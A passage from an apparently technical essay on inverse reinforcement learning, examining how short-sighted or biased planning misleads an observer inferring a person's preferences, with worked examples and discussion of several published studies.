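She is also a doubtful stand-in for a rational driver. The simulation moves in steps of 0.1 seconds, so if each planning step is one of these, even the longest horizon covers only 0.7 seconds. Chan and colleagues could not compute fully optimal driving in this environment, and a driver who looked several seconds ahead might respond to her weight on speed in other ways. (The random environments and the grid don't have this problem, because there the comparison is with a planner that solves the whole task.)

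The gains also depend on how finely the observer can tell trajectories apart. These drivers made no random errors, so Chan and colleagues had to add noise by having the observer treat each trajectory as a blurred version of the best one. If the observer could measure speed and position perfectly, even small differences between two merges might reveal the weight, and the observer could then learn as much from a horizon of 7 as from a horizon of 3.

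The other two columns come from a single speed weight, 1, and the search for the best-fitting weights began at the true weights. They therefore measure how far the method drifts from the true weights, which is an easier test than finding them. If the splits are as they seem, all three drivers merge when the speed weight is 1. The method considers only small changes to the observed trajectory, so it can't have used the fact that a driver who cared more about speed would have overtaken. Something about how short-sighted drivers merge must make the weights easier to recover, and Chan and colleagues' account, that short horizons produce more diverse behaviour, doesn't obviously explain this. The return was highest for the horizon of 5, so the most accurate weights didn't lead to the best driving.

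### Two propositions about rational behaviour

Chan and colleagues also prove that rational behaviour can be as uninformative as possible in environments where other behaviour reveals everything.

They prove in Proposition 1 that there are environments of any size in which the rational planner gives 0 bits of information about θ and some other planner that never randomises gives log |Θ|, where |Θ| is the number of equally likely reward functions. The proof uses an environment in which one action always gives a positive reward θ and the others give none. A rational planner always takes that action, whatever θ is. The other planner encodes θ in its choice of policy. With three states and two actions, there are 2³ = 8 possible policies, so the planner could number them and follow policy 5 when θ is 5. An observer who knew the numbering could tell which of eight values θ had, which is 3 bits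 of information.

Nobody plans like that, and Chan and colleagues call this planner artificial. They use it to show that the behaviour that earns the most reward need not reveal the most about preferences. Earlier work on informative behaviour made the same point with people who deliberately try to communicate, which takes more planning than acting rationally does.

Proposition 2 replaces the code with the noisy-rational model. There is one state and two actions, one of which gives reward θ and the other none. The rational person always takes the rewarded action, so her behaviour gives 0 bits of information about θ. The noisy-rational person takes it with probability 1/(1 + e^(−βθ)). This probability is different for every θ, so knowing it exactly would reveal θ, and the mutual information is again log |Θ|.

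Neither proof involves a short horizon. In both environments the rewarded action is best both immediately and in the long run, so a short-sighted person takes it too, and their choice reveals nothing about their preferences. The case for short-sightedness in particular rests on the simulations and on examples like the fork.

### How much noise reveals

Proposition 2 assumes the observer knows the policy, including its exact probabilities. A real observer sees only individual choices, and when mistakes are rare, it takes a very long time to estimate how rare they are.

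If the far-sighted walker chooses with some noise (β = 0.5) at the first fork, where F is worth 10, she goes left with probability 0.7%, 1.1%, 1.8% or 2.9% when N is worth 0, 1, 2 or 3 respectively. These probabilities all differ, so the policy contains the full 2 bits of information about N, but one walk reveals only about 0.003 bits. If N is worth 0, an observer would need to watch roughly 3,000 walks before the evidence favoured 0 over 1 by twenty to one.

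Noise can still be useful where the options are closer in value. In Chan and colleagues' random environments, moderate noise was one of the most informative departures from rationality after only 30 steps. On the ice, noise also revealed the size of the rewards, which perfectly rational behaviour did not show. A rational person may take the same route whether both rewards are worth 1 or 4, but a noisy one makes fewer mistakes when they are worth 4 because more is at stake.

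Anyone who makes mistakes can provide some of the extra information that a short-sighted person reveals compared with a perfectly rational one. Real people make mistakes, so it is fairer to compare two noisy people with different horizons. With the same noise, the walker with a horizon of 3 goes left with probability 50%, 62%, 73% or 82%, depending on her preferences. One walk reveals about 0.047 bits, which is about fourteen times as much as one walk by the noisy far-sighted walker, but far less than the 0.811 bits she would have revealed without noise. At the other fork, where the observer is unsure whether F is worth 0, 2, 4 or 8, the noisy far-sighted walker reveals 0.25 bits per walk and the noisy short-sighted one still reveals nothing. Noise greatly changes the amounts revealed in these two cases, but not which walker reveals more.

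### When a longer horizon widens the range of behaviour

A theorem from another field seems to point the opposite way. *The Dependence of Effective Planning Horizon on Model Accuracy* (Jiang, Kulesza and colleagues, 2015) examines why a program with only a rough estimate of its environment often does better if it plans less far ahead. Its explanation is that a longer horizon increases the number of policies that could turn out to be best, so errors in the estimate are more likely to make a bad policy look best.

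To make this precise, they fix the states, the actions and the reward function, and vary the transition probabilities. For each discount factor γ, they collect every policy that would be optimal under some set of transition probabilities. They prove three things about this collection:

- At γ = 0 it contains a single policy, provided each state has one action with the highest immediate reward.
- As γ rises, policies may join the collection but none ever leaves.
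- For γ close enough to 1, it contains at least |A|^(|S|−2) of the |A|^|S| possible policies, provided the highest reward isn't available in every state.

With ten states and two actions, the number of possibly optimal policies therefore grows from 1 to at least 256 out of 1,024.

At γ = 0 there is a single policy because someone who cares only about the immediate reward doesn't mind where an action leads. No policy leaves the collection as γ rises, because slowing the environment's transitions can offset the greater patience. For example, if we change any environment so that at each step the person stays where she is with probability 8/9 and otherwise moves as before, a planner with γ = 0.9 ranks all policies exactly as a planner with γ = 0.5 ranked them in the original environment. When γ is close to 1, almost any policy is optimal in some environment, such as one where following it leads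 permanently to the highest-reward state and departing from it leads to a worse one.

So far-sighted behaviour varies more across environments when the reward function is fixed. But to infer preferences, an observer needs to know how behaviour varies across reward functions when the environment is fixed. Jiang and colleagues note that if the rewards could vary as well, every policy could be optimal at every γ, because it would be optimal under a reward function that assigns 1 to each action the policy recommends and 0 to all others.

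*Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power* (2019) contains a matching result for a fixed environment. If certain policies are optimal for a reward function at one discount factor between 0 and 1, then for any other discount factor in that range, there is a reward function with exactly the same optimal policies. So if the observer rules out no reward function, patient and impatient people have the same range of possible behaviour. The difference in what their behaviour reveals about their preferences comes from how likely the observer thinks each reward function is.

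The exponential walkers at the fork illustrate this. With N worth 4, the walker with γ = 0.9 goes right if F is worth more than about 5.5, and the walker with γ = 0.7 goes right if F is worth more than about 11.7. If the observer thinks F is equally likely to be worth 6, 8, 14 or 16, the patient walker always goes right and reveals nothing, while the impatient one reveals 1 bit. If the possible values are 1, 3, 7 and 9, the patient walker reveals 1 bit and the impatient one nothing. So even when only the distant reward is uncertain, a walker who discounts it heavily can reveal more than a patient one, unlike a walker whose window excludes F.

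Xu, Doshi-Velez and Hsu (2023), in *On the Effective Horizon of Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, adapt the 2015 theorem to the case relevant here, in which the environment is fixed and the rewards vary. They too conclude that the number of possibly optimal policies grows with γ, starting from one at γ = 0. They assume that each state has a single action with the highest immediate reward. But for only one policy to be possible at γ = 0, all the candidate reward functions must also agree on which action that is. Otherwise a person who cares only about the present would act differently under different reward functions. Their result is best read as describing an observer who already knows which action has the highest immediate reward in every state. Such an observer would learn nothing from watching a completely short-sighted person, just as in the case where only F is uncertain and the walker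 can't see it.

### Watching the same person in several environments

The variation that Jiang and colleagues describe helps an observer infer someone's preferences once the observer can watch that person in more than one environment. A far-sighted person responds to where her actions lead, so each new environment gives her a new trade-off between the same rewards.

In the earlier fork, F is worth 10 and N is worth 0, 1, 2 or 3. Suppose the right-hand path crosses a bridge that is often closed, so the walker reaches F only with probability p, which she and the observer both know. The far-sighted walker, who cares about the average reward, compares N with 10p. If p is 0.15, she goes left when N is 2 or 3. The observer can then watch her at a similar fork where p is 0.25 if she went left, to tell 2 from 3, or 0.05 if she went right, to tell 0 from 1. Two walks therefore reveal N exactly, which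 is the full 2 bits.

The walker with a horizon of 3 never considers the bridge. She compares N with nothing on every walk, so the observer stays at 0.811 bits however many bridges she passes. She reveals more about her preferences than the far-sighted walker does at the original fork, but less over a series of forks with different bridges.

An observer who can close the right-hand path can learn the first 0.811 bits from a far-sighted walker too. With that path closed, the walker chooses between N and nothing, and behaves as a short-sighted walker would. Chan and colleagues wonder whether people could learn to act short-sightedly when they show a robot what they want, and say that finding out would require studies with real users. Where the robot's designers can control the setting, it may be simpler to remove the large reward and let people plan as they normally do.

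Different environments are also why the observer needs to know N. If the observer only acts for the walker at the original fork, copying the far-sighted walker is enough, since she goes to F and N makes no difference. If the path to F closes and a new path offers a reward of 2, the observer has to know whether N is worth more than 2. Chan and colleagues prove a version of this point in their appendix. They construct an environment in which a rational person acts the same way whatever θ is, and a series of altered environments in which nobody can choose well in all of them without knowing θ. A noisy-rational person's policy in the original environment would be enough to determine θ.

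### Learning from several imperfect people

An observer may also be able to compare people who differ in skill. In *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Sub-optimal Experts*, Poiani, Curti and colleagues (2024) study an observer who sees one optimal person and several less skilled ones, all with the same rewards, such as professional and amateur racing drivers. They find that observing the less skilled people as well can greatly reduce the set of reward functions that fit everyone's behaviour.

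Suppose that F is worth 10 and that N could be worth anything. A walker who makes no mistakes goes right, so N is worth at most 10. Another walker with the same tastes goes left, and the observer knows that she never chooses an option worth over 2 less than the best one, so N is worth at least 8. From both walks, the observer can infer that N is worth between 8 and 10.

*Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator* (Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues, 2026) drops the assumption that someone behaves optimally. The observer has an upper limit on how far each person's behaviour falls short of the best, and keeps only the reward functions consistent with all the limits. Adding another person never enlarges this set, and is sure to shrink it if she does things that nobody else has done and her limit is tight enough. Under suitable conditions, the observer can recover rewards under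 which the truly best behaviour is optimal, even if nobody came close to behaving that way, as long as people's mistakes are varied enough.

These results have an advantage over Chan and colleagues' approach because they don't require a model of how each person plans. But the observer does need limits on how much people lose by their choices, and a short horizon doesn't set one. At the original fork, a walker with a horizon of 3 loses 6 by going left when N is worth 4 and F is worth 10, and she would lose 996 if F were worth 1,000. To limit her loss, the observer would have to know roughly how much F could be worth.

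## What goes wrong when a short-sighted person is taken for a far-sighted one?

An observer who overestimates how far ahead someone plans tends to conclude that she doesn't want the distant things she fails to pursue, and watching her for longer makes the observer more certain of this wrong conclusion.

The observer at the original fork thought F was equally likely to be worth 2 or 10, and assumed that β = 0.5 and that the walker could see F. If F is really worth 10 but the walker's horizon is 3, too short for her to see F, this observer is 94% sure that F is worth 2 after she turns left once and 99.6% sure after she turns left twice. An observer who knew her horizon would have stayed at 50%.

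Suppose her choices are noisy too, with the same β, so that she goes left on 88% of walks. In ten walks she will typically go left nine times and right once. Each left turn multiplies the odds that F is worth 2 by about 15, and each right turn divides them by about 3.5, so after ten walks the odds are about 14 billion to one. More data would correct a bad prior, but it doesn't correct this mistake, which is in P(ξ | θ), the observer's account of how she chooses. The observer applies the same account in the Bayesian update after every walk.

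The observer may not notice the mistake. If F could have any value, the observer's estimate would settle at 0, because a walker who sees everything and finds nothing at F also goes left on 88% of walks. From then on, the observer would correctly predict how often the short-sighted walker goes left at this fork.

The error matters when the observer has to choose a path for her. Before watching her, the observer expects F to be worth 6 and would send her right, where she would get 10. After watching her turn left once, the observer expects F to be worth about 2.5 and sends her left, where she gets 4.

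### Worse than not watching

Chan and colleagues found the same problem when they had an observer interpret all the simulated biased planners from their random environments with one noisy-rational model (β = 10). The observer did far worse than one who used the correct model for each planner, and the choice of model mattered much more than which bias the planner had. The observer could even do worse than someone who ignored the behaviour and kept to the prior. They found similar harm in the driving simulation, where the drivers planned only a few steps ahead.

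Their measure, log loss, penalises confident mistakes heavily. At the fork, the observer starts with a log loss of ln 2, or 0.69 nats. If F really is equally likely to be worth 2 or 10, then after the observer sees the short-sighted walker make one walk, the average log loss rises to 1.36 nats under the wrong model and stays at 0.69 under the right one. When F is worth 10 and she goes left twice, the loss under the wrong model is about 5.5 nats.

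A high β makes the observer more confident. With β = 10, a single left turn at the fork would give odds of about 10²⁶ to one that F is worth 2. (This figure doesn't apply to the random environments, where the rewards have a different scale.) With β = 0.1, the same turn would raise the observer's probability for that value only from 0.5 to 0.61. Some of the error in the simulations may therefore come from assuming that people rarely make mistakes, but testing a single value of β can't show how much. An observer with a low β still goes wrong, but more slowly. With β = 0.1, the odds after nine left turns and one right turn would still be 36 to one in favour of the wrong value.

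Chan and colleagues show a person on the ice grid heading for a reward at the bottom when there is another at the top. A noisy-rational person would take that route only if the bottom reward was not much smaller than the top one, so the observer concludes this. But someone who counts at most four rewards ahead (a horizon of 3 or less, on the convention used here) sees only the bottom reward, so she would take the same route even if the top one were far larger.

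### Getting the bias roughly right

Nobody has a perfect model of how a person plans, so Chan and colleagues also tested observers with approximate models. Some were given the type of bias but not its strength, and in many cases they did much better than the observer that assumed noisy rationality. Others assumed the wrong kind of short-sightedness (a low γ when the person really stopped after h updates, or the reverse), and they also did better than the noisy-rational observer.

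This is encouraging, though the standard is low. The noisy-rational observer can do worse than the prior, so beating that observer doesn't guarantee that watching the behaviour improved on the prior.

At the fork, the walker has a horizon of 3, F is worth 10, and every observer uses β = 0.5.

| What the observer assumes | Probability that F is worth 2, after one left turn | Odds that F is worth 2, after nine left turns and one right |
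|---|---|---|
| Horizon of 5 or more, no discounting | 0.94 | 14 billion to 1 |
| Exponential, γ = 0.9 | 0.78 | 28,000 to 1 |
| Exponential, γ = 0.7 | 0.56 | 7 to 1 |
| Horizon of 2, 3 or 4 | 0.50 | 1 to 1 |

An observer who assumes a horizon of 2 or 4 has the wrong number but makes no error, because F is out of view in both cases. An observer who assumes γ = 0.7 expects the walker to give F a little weight, so each left turn counts as weak evidence against it. After another ten walks like the first ten, the odds would be 46 to one, so the rough model only delays the error. In Chan and colleagues' random environments, the observer saw at most 30 steps of behaviour, so some of the approximate models might have failed with more.

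### Doughnuts twice, the café once

Hyperbolic discounting can mislead an observer in much the same way. On the straight road, the hyperbolic walker sets out for F but stops at N, so an observer who sees only where she stops will think she prefers N. Evans and colleagues give the example of someone who smokes every day, wishes she could quit and regrets each cigarette. A model might predict her next cigarette very well and still be wrong about what she values. In slides on the work, Evans and colleagues say they wanted to show that such mistakes occur in simple, everyday situations.

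The example is set in a small grid of streets with a vegetarian café, a noodle shop and two branches of a doughnut shop. A person walks to one of them and eats. Each place gives one reward on arrival and another a step later, so a place with a large immediate reward can be tempting when the person is near it, even if its total reward is lower.

The observer has to jointly infer the rewards, the discount parameter k, the amount of noise, the person's beliefs about which places are open, and whether she is naive, sophisticated or doesn't discount at all. Evans and colleagues gave each unknown a uniform prior within limits, divided the continuous ones into a grid of values, and applied Bayes' rule to every combination.

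Suppose someone sets out for the café by the shortest route but goes into the second doughnut shop on the way. If she knows the area, she is either very erratic or naive. If she is naive, the café must be worth more to her than doughnuts, or she would not have set out for it. But it can't be worth much more, or she would have walked past the shop. Suppose someone else reaches the café by a longer route that avoids the shop. She may be sophisticated and avoiding temptation. If the noodle shop is closed, she may instead have been heading there without knowing it was closed.

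In the most striking case, the same person makes three trips, eating doughnuts twice and going to the café once by the longer route. An observer who allows for time inconsistency still gives a probability of 0.59 that she prefers the café, meaning that its total reward is higher before discounting. This is because someone who liked doughnuts best would have no reason to walk around the doughnut shop. An observer who leaves out time inconsistency concludes that she prefers doughnuts, has to treat the café trip as noise, and so makes vague predictions about her next choice.

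A probability of 0.59 is not much above even, and it depends on the priors. It rises if the observer initially thinks very erratic behaviour is less likely. The example is better evidence that one informative choice can outweigh two ordinary ones than of what this person wants.

Allowing for mistaken beliefs would also help at the fork. Suppose the observer still assumes a long horizon but thinks there is a 20% chance that the walker doesn't know F exists. After one left turn, the probability that F is worth 2 is 0.78 instead of 0.94. After nine left turns and one right it is 0.73, and after 88 left turns and 12 right it is back to 0.50. More data now reduces the error, because a walker who doesn't know about F behaves exactly like one who doesn't plan that far ahead.

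Evans and colleagues had no real person's preferences to check their method against, so they asked people to interpret the same trips. In one experiment, 120 people, who knew that the walker had accurate information, first saw two trips that suggested the walker preferred the café. They then rated four explanations of a further trip. For the short route that ended in doughnuts, they rated giving in to temptation highest. For the long route to the café, they favoured avoiding temptation over wanting variety or liking long walks.

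Another 71 people each saw one of the two trips without this background and wrote their own explanations. They mentioned mistaken beliefs (she didn't know that the closer doughnut shop was open) or simple preferences (she likes the second shop better) more often than temptation. The model also ranked temptation lower, and its three most likely kinds of explanation for each trip were the same as people's.

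Fifty people saw all three trips, and 54% of them judged that the person preferred the café. Evans and colleagues give a 95% margin of 7 percentage points, but that is about one standard error for 50 people. The usual 95% margin would be about 14 points, so the result is compatible with an even split. It still shows that many people don't just count choices, since anyone who did would have said doughnuts. Agreement with human judges is also a limited test of accuracy, because the judges could share the model's mistakes. Evans and colleagues list finding a better standard as a priority for further work.

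### Assuming too short or too long a horizon

In *Preferences Implicit in the State of the World*, Shah, Krasheninnikov and colleagues (2019) studied a different kind of inference problem and varied the horizon that the observer assumed, making it both shorter and longer than the true one. The observer is a household robot that never sees Alice act, only the state of a room after she has been busy there for some time. If a vase stands unbroken where people often walk, she probably took care to avoid it.

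The robot considers everything Alice could have done over the last T steps, assumes she chose noisily, and looks for the rewards that make the present state most likely. T is both the number of steps she has been acting and the number she planned for, so if T is wrong, the robot is wrong about both. Shah and colleagues then had the robot act on the inferred rewards together with its original instructions, and scored the result by Alice's true reward function.

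When the robot assumed too small a T, it performed worse because it learned little. One or two actions could have served many goals, so the robot remained unsure what Alice wanted.

When T was too large, the robot still learned what to avoid, since a vase that survives 100 steps is even better evidence that Alice cared about it than one that survives ten. But it did worse at learning what she wanted done. In one room she had put two apples in a basket. If each apple takes five steps to pick and carry, the task would have taken all of her time over ten steps but only a tenth of it over 100, so a robot that assumes 100 steps concludes that she doesn't care much about apples.

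Another room had a toy train that runs for ten steps on a battery. With T at 100, the only history that fits what the robot sees has Alice waiting until step 98 to put the battery in. No plausible preferences explain this delay well, so the robot performed worse.

At worst, the robot did about as well as it would have done by following its instructions alone. An observer who relies entirely on behaviour has no instructions to fall back on, so it lacks this safeguard. Shah and colleagues also warn that people make long plans in stages, and that an observer who assumes too short a horizon may see only part of a plan and infer bad rewards from it.

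In the fork, suppose F is known to be worth 10 and N is equally likely to be worth 0, 1, 2 or 3. A walker with a horizon of 5 nearly always goes right. An observer who assumes her horizon is 3 thinks she is turning down N for nothing. With β = 0.5, the observer's probability that N is worth 0 rises from 0.25 to 0.38 after one right turn and to 0.94 after ten in a row, even if N is really worth 3. Assuming too short a horizon can therefore make near rewards look unwanted, just as assuming too long a one does for distant rewards.

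### How large an error is harmless?

Every model of a person is somewhat wrong, so it matters whether a slightly wrong model leads to only slightly wrong inferred preferences. *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2022) analyses how far behaviour can depart from each of the standard models before the inferred reward function is faulty. *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (2024) examines how close the inferred rewards stay to the true ones, and treats wrong parameters in the planner as a separate case. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) adds that better psychology and machine learning can reduce the errors but never remove them all.

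Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, prove one discouraging result and one encouraging one. They measure the error in the observer's model of the person by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the average of log(p/q) over the person's actions, where p is the true probability of an action and q is its probability under the model. The divergence is zero when the model's probabilities match the true ones.

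The discouraging theorem applies when actions are continuous, like the angle of a steering wheel. For any data and any assumed model, there is a possible person whose behaviour is as close to the model as you like, in every state and for every reward function, but whose preferences the observer gets badly wrong. The squared error is more than half the maximum possible. Hong and colleagues construct this person by adding a very narrow spike of probability at each action in the data. The spikes are too narrow to increase the divergence from the model much, but the observer treats the actions under them as ordinary evidence. Hong and colleagues acknowledge that a real person is unlikely to be biased towards exactly the actions an observer happens to record.

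The encouraging theorem says that, on average over possible data,

squared error in the rewards ≤ (2/c) × divergence

where the divergence is averaged over the states the person visits. The constant c comes from an assumption called strong log-concavity. Roughly, as the rewards vary, the logarithm of each action's probability has to curve downwards by at least c everywhere. This rules out the spikes. It also requires the person's behaviour to respond to every reward that the observer wants to learn.

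A walker with a horizon of 3 doesn't meet that requirement. If we treat the fork as a single decision, her probability of going left is the same for every value of F, so there is no curvature. That makes c zero, and the theorem gives no guarantee. Hong and colleagues also assume that the data uniquely determine the true rewards, which fails here for the same reason. For an exponential walker with γ = 0.7 and their noise level (β = 1), c is at most 0.007, so the multiplier 2/c is at least 280. With γ = 0.99, the multiplier could be as low as 9, so the guarantee is weakest for the people whose short-sightedness is most likely to mislead an observer.

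Hong and colleagues do consider short-sightedness, but as a wrong discount factor. If the person uses γ\* and the observer assumes γ̃, they prove that the divergence is at most

2|A| · R · |γ̃ − γ\*| / ((1 − γ̃)(1 − γ\*))

where |A| is the number of actions and R the largest possible reward. With two actions, R = 10, γ\* = 0.7 and γ̃ = 0.99, the limit is about 3,900 nats. The actual divergence at the fork is about 2.5. The formula shows that a small error in γ has a limited effect, but it says little about the size of the effect when the observer assumes a very patient person.

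Suppose a walker has a discount factor of γ = 0.7, and that N is worth 4 to her and F is worth 10. An observer knows how noisy her choices are and watches an unlimited number of her walks. If the observer assumes γ = 0.71, he will estimate F at 9.6. If he assumes 0.9, he will estimate it at 5.0, and if he assumes no discounting, he will estimate it at 3.7, which is below N's value of 4.

With a fixed window, the error grows in jumps. Changing the assumed horizon by one step can make no difference or ruin the inference, depending on whether the change brings a reward into view. If the walker's horizon is 3 and the observer assumes 4, both models give the same choice probabilities at the fork, so the divergence is zero. If the observer assumes 5, the divergence rises to 2.3 nats (with β = 0.5) and the estimate of F settles at 0.

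This also explains why Hong and colleagues can be optimistic while Chan and colleagues, who share an author with them, are not. Treating a strongly biased person as noisily rational is a large error, so it can cause large errors in the inferred rewards without contradicting the encouraging theorem.

Simulations by Hong and colleagues fit that theorem. In three grid environments, the person could stop at a waypoint worth 1 or take a longer, more dangerous route to a goal of unknown, larger value. The lower her γ, the more she preferred the waypoint. As her behaviour moved away from the observer's model, the error in the inferred value of the goal grew, but less than proportionally.

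They also recorded ten people playing Lunar Lander, a game about landing a spacecraft on a pad, and trained a program to imitate them. The observer had to infer where the pad was. Its error shrank as its model of the players got closer to the imitation program, and there was no sign that a small mismatch caused a large error. However, the players mainly struggled to allow for gravity, so the result is only indirect evidence about limited foresight.

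### When a shorter assumed horizon helps

Some evidence supports deliberately assuming a shorter horizon than the person really has. Xu and colleagues studied an observer who sees an optimal expert with discount factor γ₀ = 0.99 and may choose any lower γ̂ when inferring her rewards. The observer then uses the inferred reward function and γ̂ together to compute a policy.

Their main theorem limits how much worse this policy can be than the expert's. With N observed choices, |S| states and a largest reward of R, the loss is, with probability at least 1 − δ, no more than

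(2R / (1 − γ̂)²) · √( log(|S||Π| / 2δ) / 2N ) + R(γ₀ − γ̂) / ((1 − γ₀)(1 − γ̂))

Here |Π| is the number of policies that could be optimal at γ̂, and it grows with γ̂. The left-hand term covers errors from having too little data. It also grows with γ̂, because more policies can fit the few observed choices by chance. The right-hand term covers the error from planning with the wrong discount factor, and it disappears when γ̂ reaches γ₀. The best value of γ̂ may lie between the extremes.

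The theorem is more useful for explaining the trade-off than for estimating its size. With γ₀ = 0.99, no policy can lose more than 100R, yet at γ̂ = 0.9 the right-hand term alone is 90R. One step of the proof also shows only that some reward function consistent with the data is close to the true one, not that an algorithm will pick it.

The experiments are more persuasive. Xu and colleagues used two standard inference methods on four kinds of grid task and counted the states in which the resulting policy's action differed from the expert's. For every task and amount of data, the best γ̂ was below 0.99. The observer doesn't need to know this value in advance. Xu and colleagues set aside a fifth of the observed choices, tried 20 discount factors on the rest, and kept the one that best predicted the held-out choices. That factor did nearly as well as the best available one.

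The best γ̂ was high with very few observations, fell sharply as data increased, and then slowly rose again. Xu and colleagues explain that an observer who has seen almost nothing needs a long horizon to guess what the expert would do in unfamiliar states. With a moderate amount of data, overfitting becomes the larger problem. So even in these tasks, assuming a short horizon whenever data are scarce is too simple a rule.

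The expert in these experiments was also far-sighted, and counting matching actions doesn't test whether the observer recovered her preferences. Suppose the walker has a horizon of 5 and always goes right. An observer who assumes a horizon of 3 could match every choice by wrongly assuming there is a reward larger than N two steps along the right-hand path. If a landslide then buried F, the observer would still send her right, where there would be no reward.

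## Can preferences and planning horizon be inferred together?

An observer who sees the walker only at the original fork can't infer both her preferences and her planning horizon. If the walker always goes left, she may see all the way to F and think it is worth 2, or she may have a horizon of 3 and think it is worth 10. Noise in her choices doesn't help, because with β = 0.5 she goes left on 88% of walks whether she can't see F or sees it and thinks it is worth nothing. To infer both, the observer has to see her choose somewhere else too.

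### Moving the far reward

Suppose F moves two steps closer, to a delay of 3, and nothing else changes. The short-sighted walker now sees a reward worth 10 and goes right with probability 95%. The far-sighted walker who doesn't care about F still goes right with probability 12%. One right turn therefore favours the short-sighted explanation by eight to one, and one left turn favours the far-sighted explanation by about nineteen to one.

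A left turn is less informative if her horizon could be only 2, because F would still be out of view. The observer can then bring F to a delay of 2, level with N. Any discount function that depends only on the delay now gives both rewards the same weight, so if she can see two steps ahead, her choice shows only which reward she prefers. Once the observer knows that, moving F away again step by step shows where she gives up on it. Without noise, four walkers who all go left at the original fork would choose as follows:

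| Walker | F at delay 2 | Delay 3 | Delay 4 | Delay 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Horizon of 5, F worth 2 | left | left | left | left |
| Horizon of 3, F worth 10 | right | right | left | left |
| Horizon of 4, F worth 10 | right | right | right | left |
| Exponential, γ = 0.7, F worth 10 | right | right | right | left |

The last two walkers differ only when the size of the reward changes, because only the exponential walker responds to a larger F at a delay of 5.

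In general, the observer needs data in which the delay before a reward varies while its value to the person and her way of planning stay the same. Such data can come from her starting in different places on different days, without anyone moving the reward. But either condition can fail. The shorter path may be more pleasant in itself. A walker who relies on memory beyond her planning window may act on where F used to be. And if people plan further ahead on harder problems, as they may have done in the gem task, her horizon may differ between the two forks.

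### Any preferences fit any behaviour

The moved-reward test assumes that the walker heads for the best thing she can see. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, prove that without assumptions about how someone plans, an observer can learn nothing about her reward function. Any reward function can produce any policy under some planner, because a planner could ignore the rewards and always return the observed policy.

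More forks don't help, since Armstrong and Mindermann already allow the observer to know what the person would do in every situation. They describe several other planners and reward functions that would also fit. Three explanations of a walker who really has a horizon of 3, and who goes left at the original fork and right at the moved one, are:

- She wants nothing, and simply turns left at one fork and right at the other.
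- She has a horizon of 0 and gets a reward of 1 for each turn she makes, whichever turn that is.
- N is worth −4 to her and F is worth −10, and she always heads for the worst thing within three steps.

The explanation with a horizon of 0 is a particular problem because it uses an ordinary fixed-window planner. Even an observer who knows that she plans this way can't infer her horizon if the reward function can assign a reward to any action in any place.

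The practical loss could be large. Armstrong and Mindermann measure it by regret, which is how much less reward a policy earns than the best policy would. They cite a 2017 theorem by Everitt and colleagues, which implies that whatever an observer does on the person's behalf, some reward function makes the regret at least half the largest possible.

Preferring the simplest explanation does little to rule out a planner that ignores rewards and has a lifetime of behaviour written into it. Armstrong and Mindermann measure complexity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes the planner and the reward function. With one extra instruction, which applies the planner to the rewards, a program for the true pair also produces the person's policy. Another short instruction can wrap that policy in a planner that ignores rewards, so this empty explanation is never much longer than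 the true one. Reversing both the planner and the rewards, as in the walker who seeks the worst, adds little more than two minus signs to the program.

For a real human, they argue, the true pair is more complex than the empty ones, so a preference for simplicity would favour the empty ones. This argument depends on the programming language used to measure complexity, and they give it as a semi-formal result for "reasonable" languages, a term nobody has managed to define. For someone as simple as the walker, the explanations differ by only a few instructions, so simplicity hardly favours any of them.

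Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that the observer needs "normative assumptions" about the planner or the rewards, and that observation alone can't supply these assumptions. They point out that people often agree about when somebody is being irrational, which suggests that people share such assumptions. Asking the walker what she wants doesn't avoid the problem, because her answer is also behaviour, and the observer has to assume that she is trying to tell the truth.

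### How much a few assumptions restore

At the two forks, fairly weak assumptions are enough. Suppose the observer assumes that rewards are attached to places rather than turns, that the walker heads towards what she values, and that her planning horizon is the same at both forks. The observer knows that N is worth 4 and β is 0.5, but thinks the walker's horizon is equally likely to be 3 or 5 and F is equally likely to be worth 0 or 10.

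If she goes left again and again at the original fork, the observer can rule out only a horizon of 5 with F worth 10. Each of the other three combinations ends up with a probability of one third, and stays there. If the observer sees her go left once at the original fork and then right once at the moved one, the probabilities are:

| | F is worth 0 | F is worth 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Horizon of 3 | 10% | 77% |
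| Horizon of 5 | 10% | 4% |

Two walks are now enough to make the correct combination by far the most likely. Evans and colleagues' joint inference from the doughnut trips works the same way, with more unknowns.

This doesn't refute Armstrong and Mindermann, who never claimed that inference fails once the observer has suitable assumptions. The remaining disagreement is about where those assumptions come from and how much harm a wrong one does. One suggestion is to derive them from the idea that people use limited thinking time well, so that many apparent biases would be the best available strategies in the environment where humans evolved. Armstrong and Mindermann consider this extremely difficult in practice. They also object that it wrongly treats human goals as roughly the same as evolution's.

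### The discount factor in economics

Economists face the same problem in dynamic discrete choice, a field that infers preferences from sequences of decisions, such as buying and selling cars. In *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Rawat and Rust (2026) survey this field together with inverse reinforcement learning and show that the two have arrived at nearly the same mathematics. Both usually rely on the noisy-rational model, but economists interpret it differently. They assume that the person always picks what is best for her, though sometimes for passing reasons that the observer can't see.

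In an environment with ten states and two actions, an observer has to infer 20 rewards, one for each action in each state. The data give only ten independent numbers, the probability of the first action in each state, because the two probabilities add up to 1. So the data can't determine all the rewards, even if the observer knows the discount factor γ and the layout of the environment.

A common remedy is to assume that the reward for one action in each state is known. Rawat and Rust give the example of people reading a story in instalments, where the modeller sets the reward for giving up at zero. That leaves ten unknown rewards and ten probabilities, so no information is left to determine the discount factor, γ. Whatever discount factor the observer assumes, some set of rewards will fit the choices perfectly. Economists associate this classic result, that behaviour doesn't identify the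 discount factor without further restrictions, with John Rust (1994) and with Thierry Magnac and David Thesmar (2002).

Rawat and Rust describe a reward function that shows why. The reward for each action is the logarithm of the probability that the person takes it. In these models, the value of a state is the logarithm of the sum of exp(Q) over the actions. If the future is worth nothing, Q is just the reward, so exp(Q) is the action's probability. The probabilities sum to 1, and the logarithm of 1 is 0, so every state does have a value of 0, and discounting the future more or less heavily changes nothing. For a walker who goes left on 88% of walks, the reward is −0.13 for turning left and −2.13 for turning right, and these rewards fit equally well with γ = 0 and γ = 0.99. Like the explanation with a horizon of 0, this one puts all the rewards on the turns themselves.

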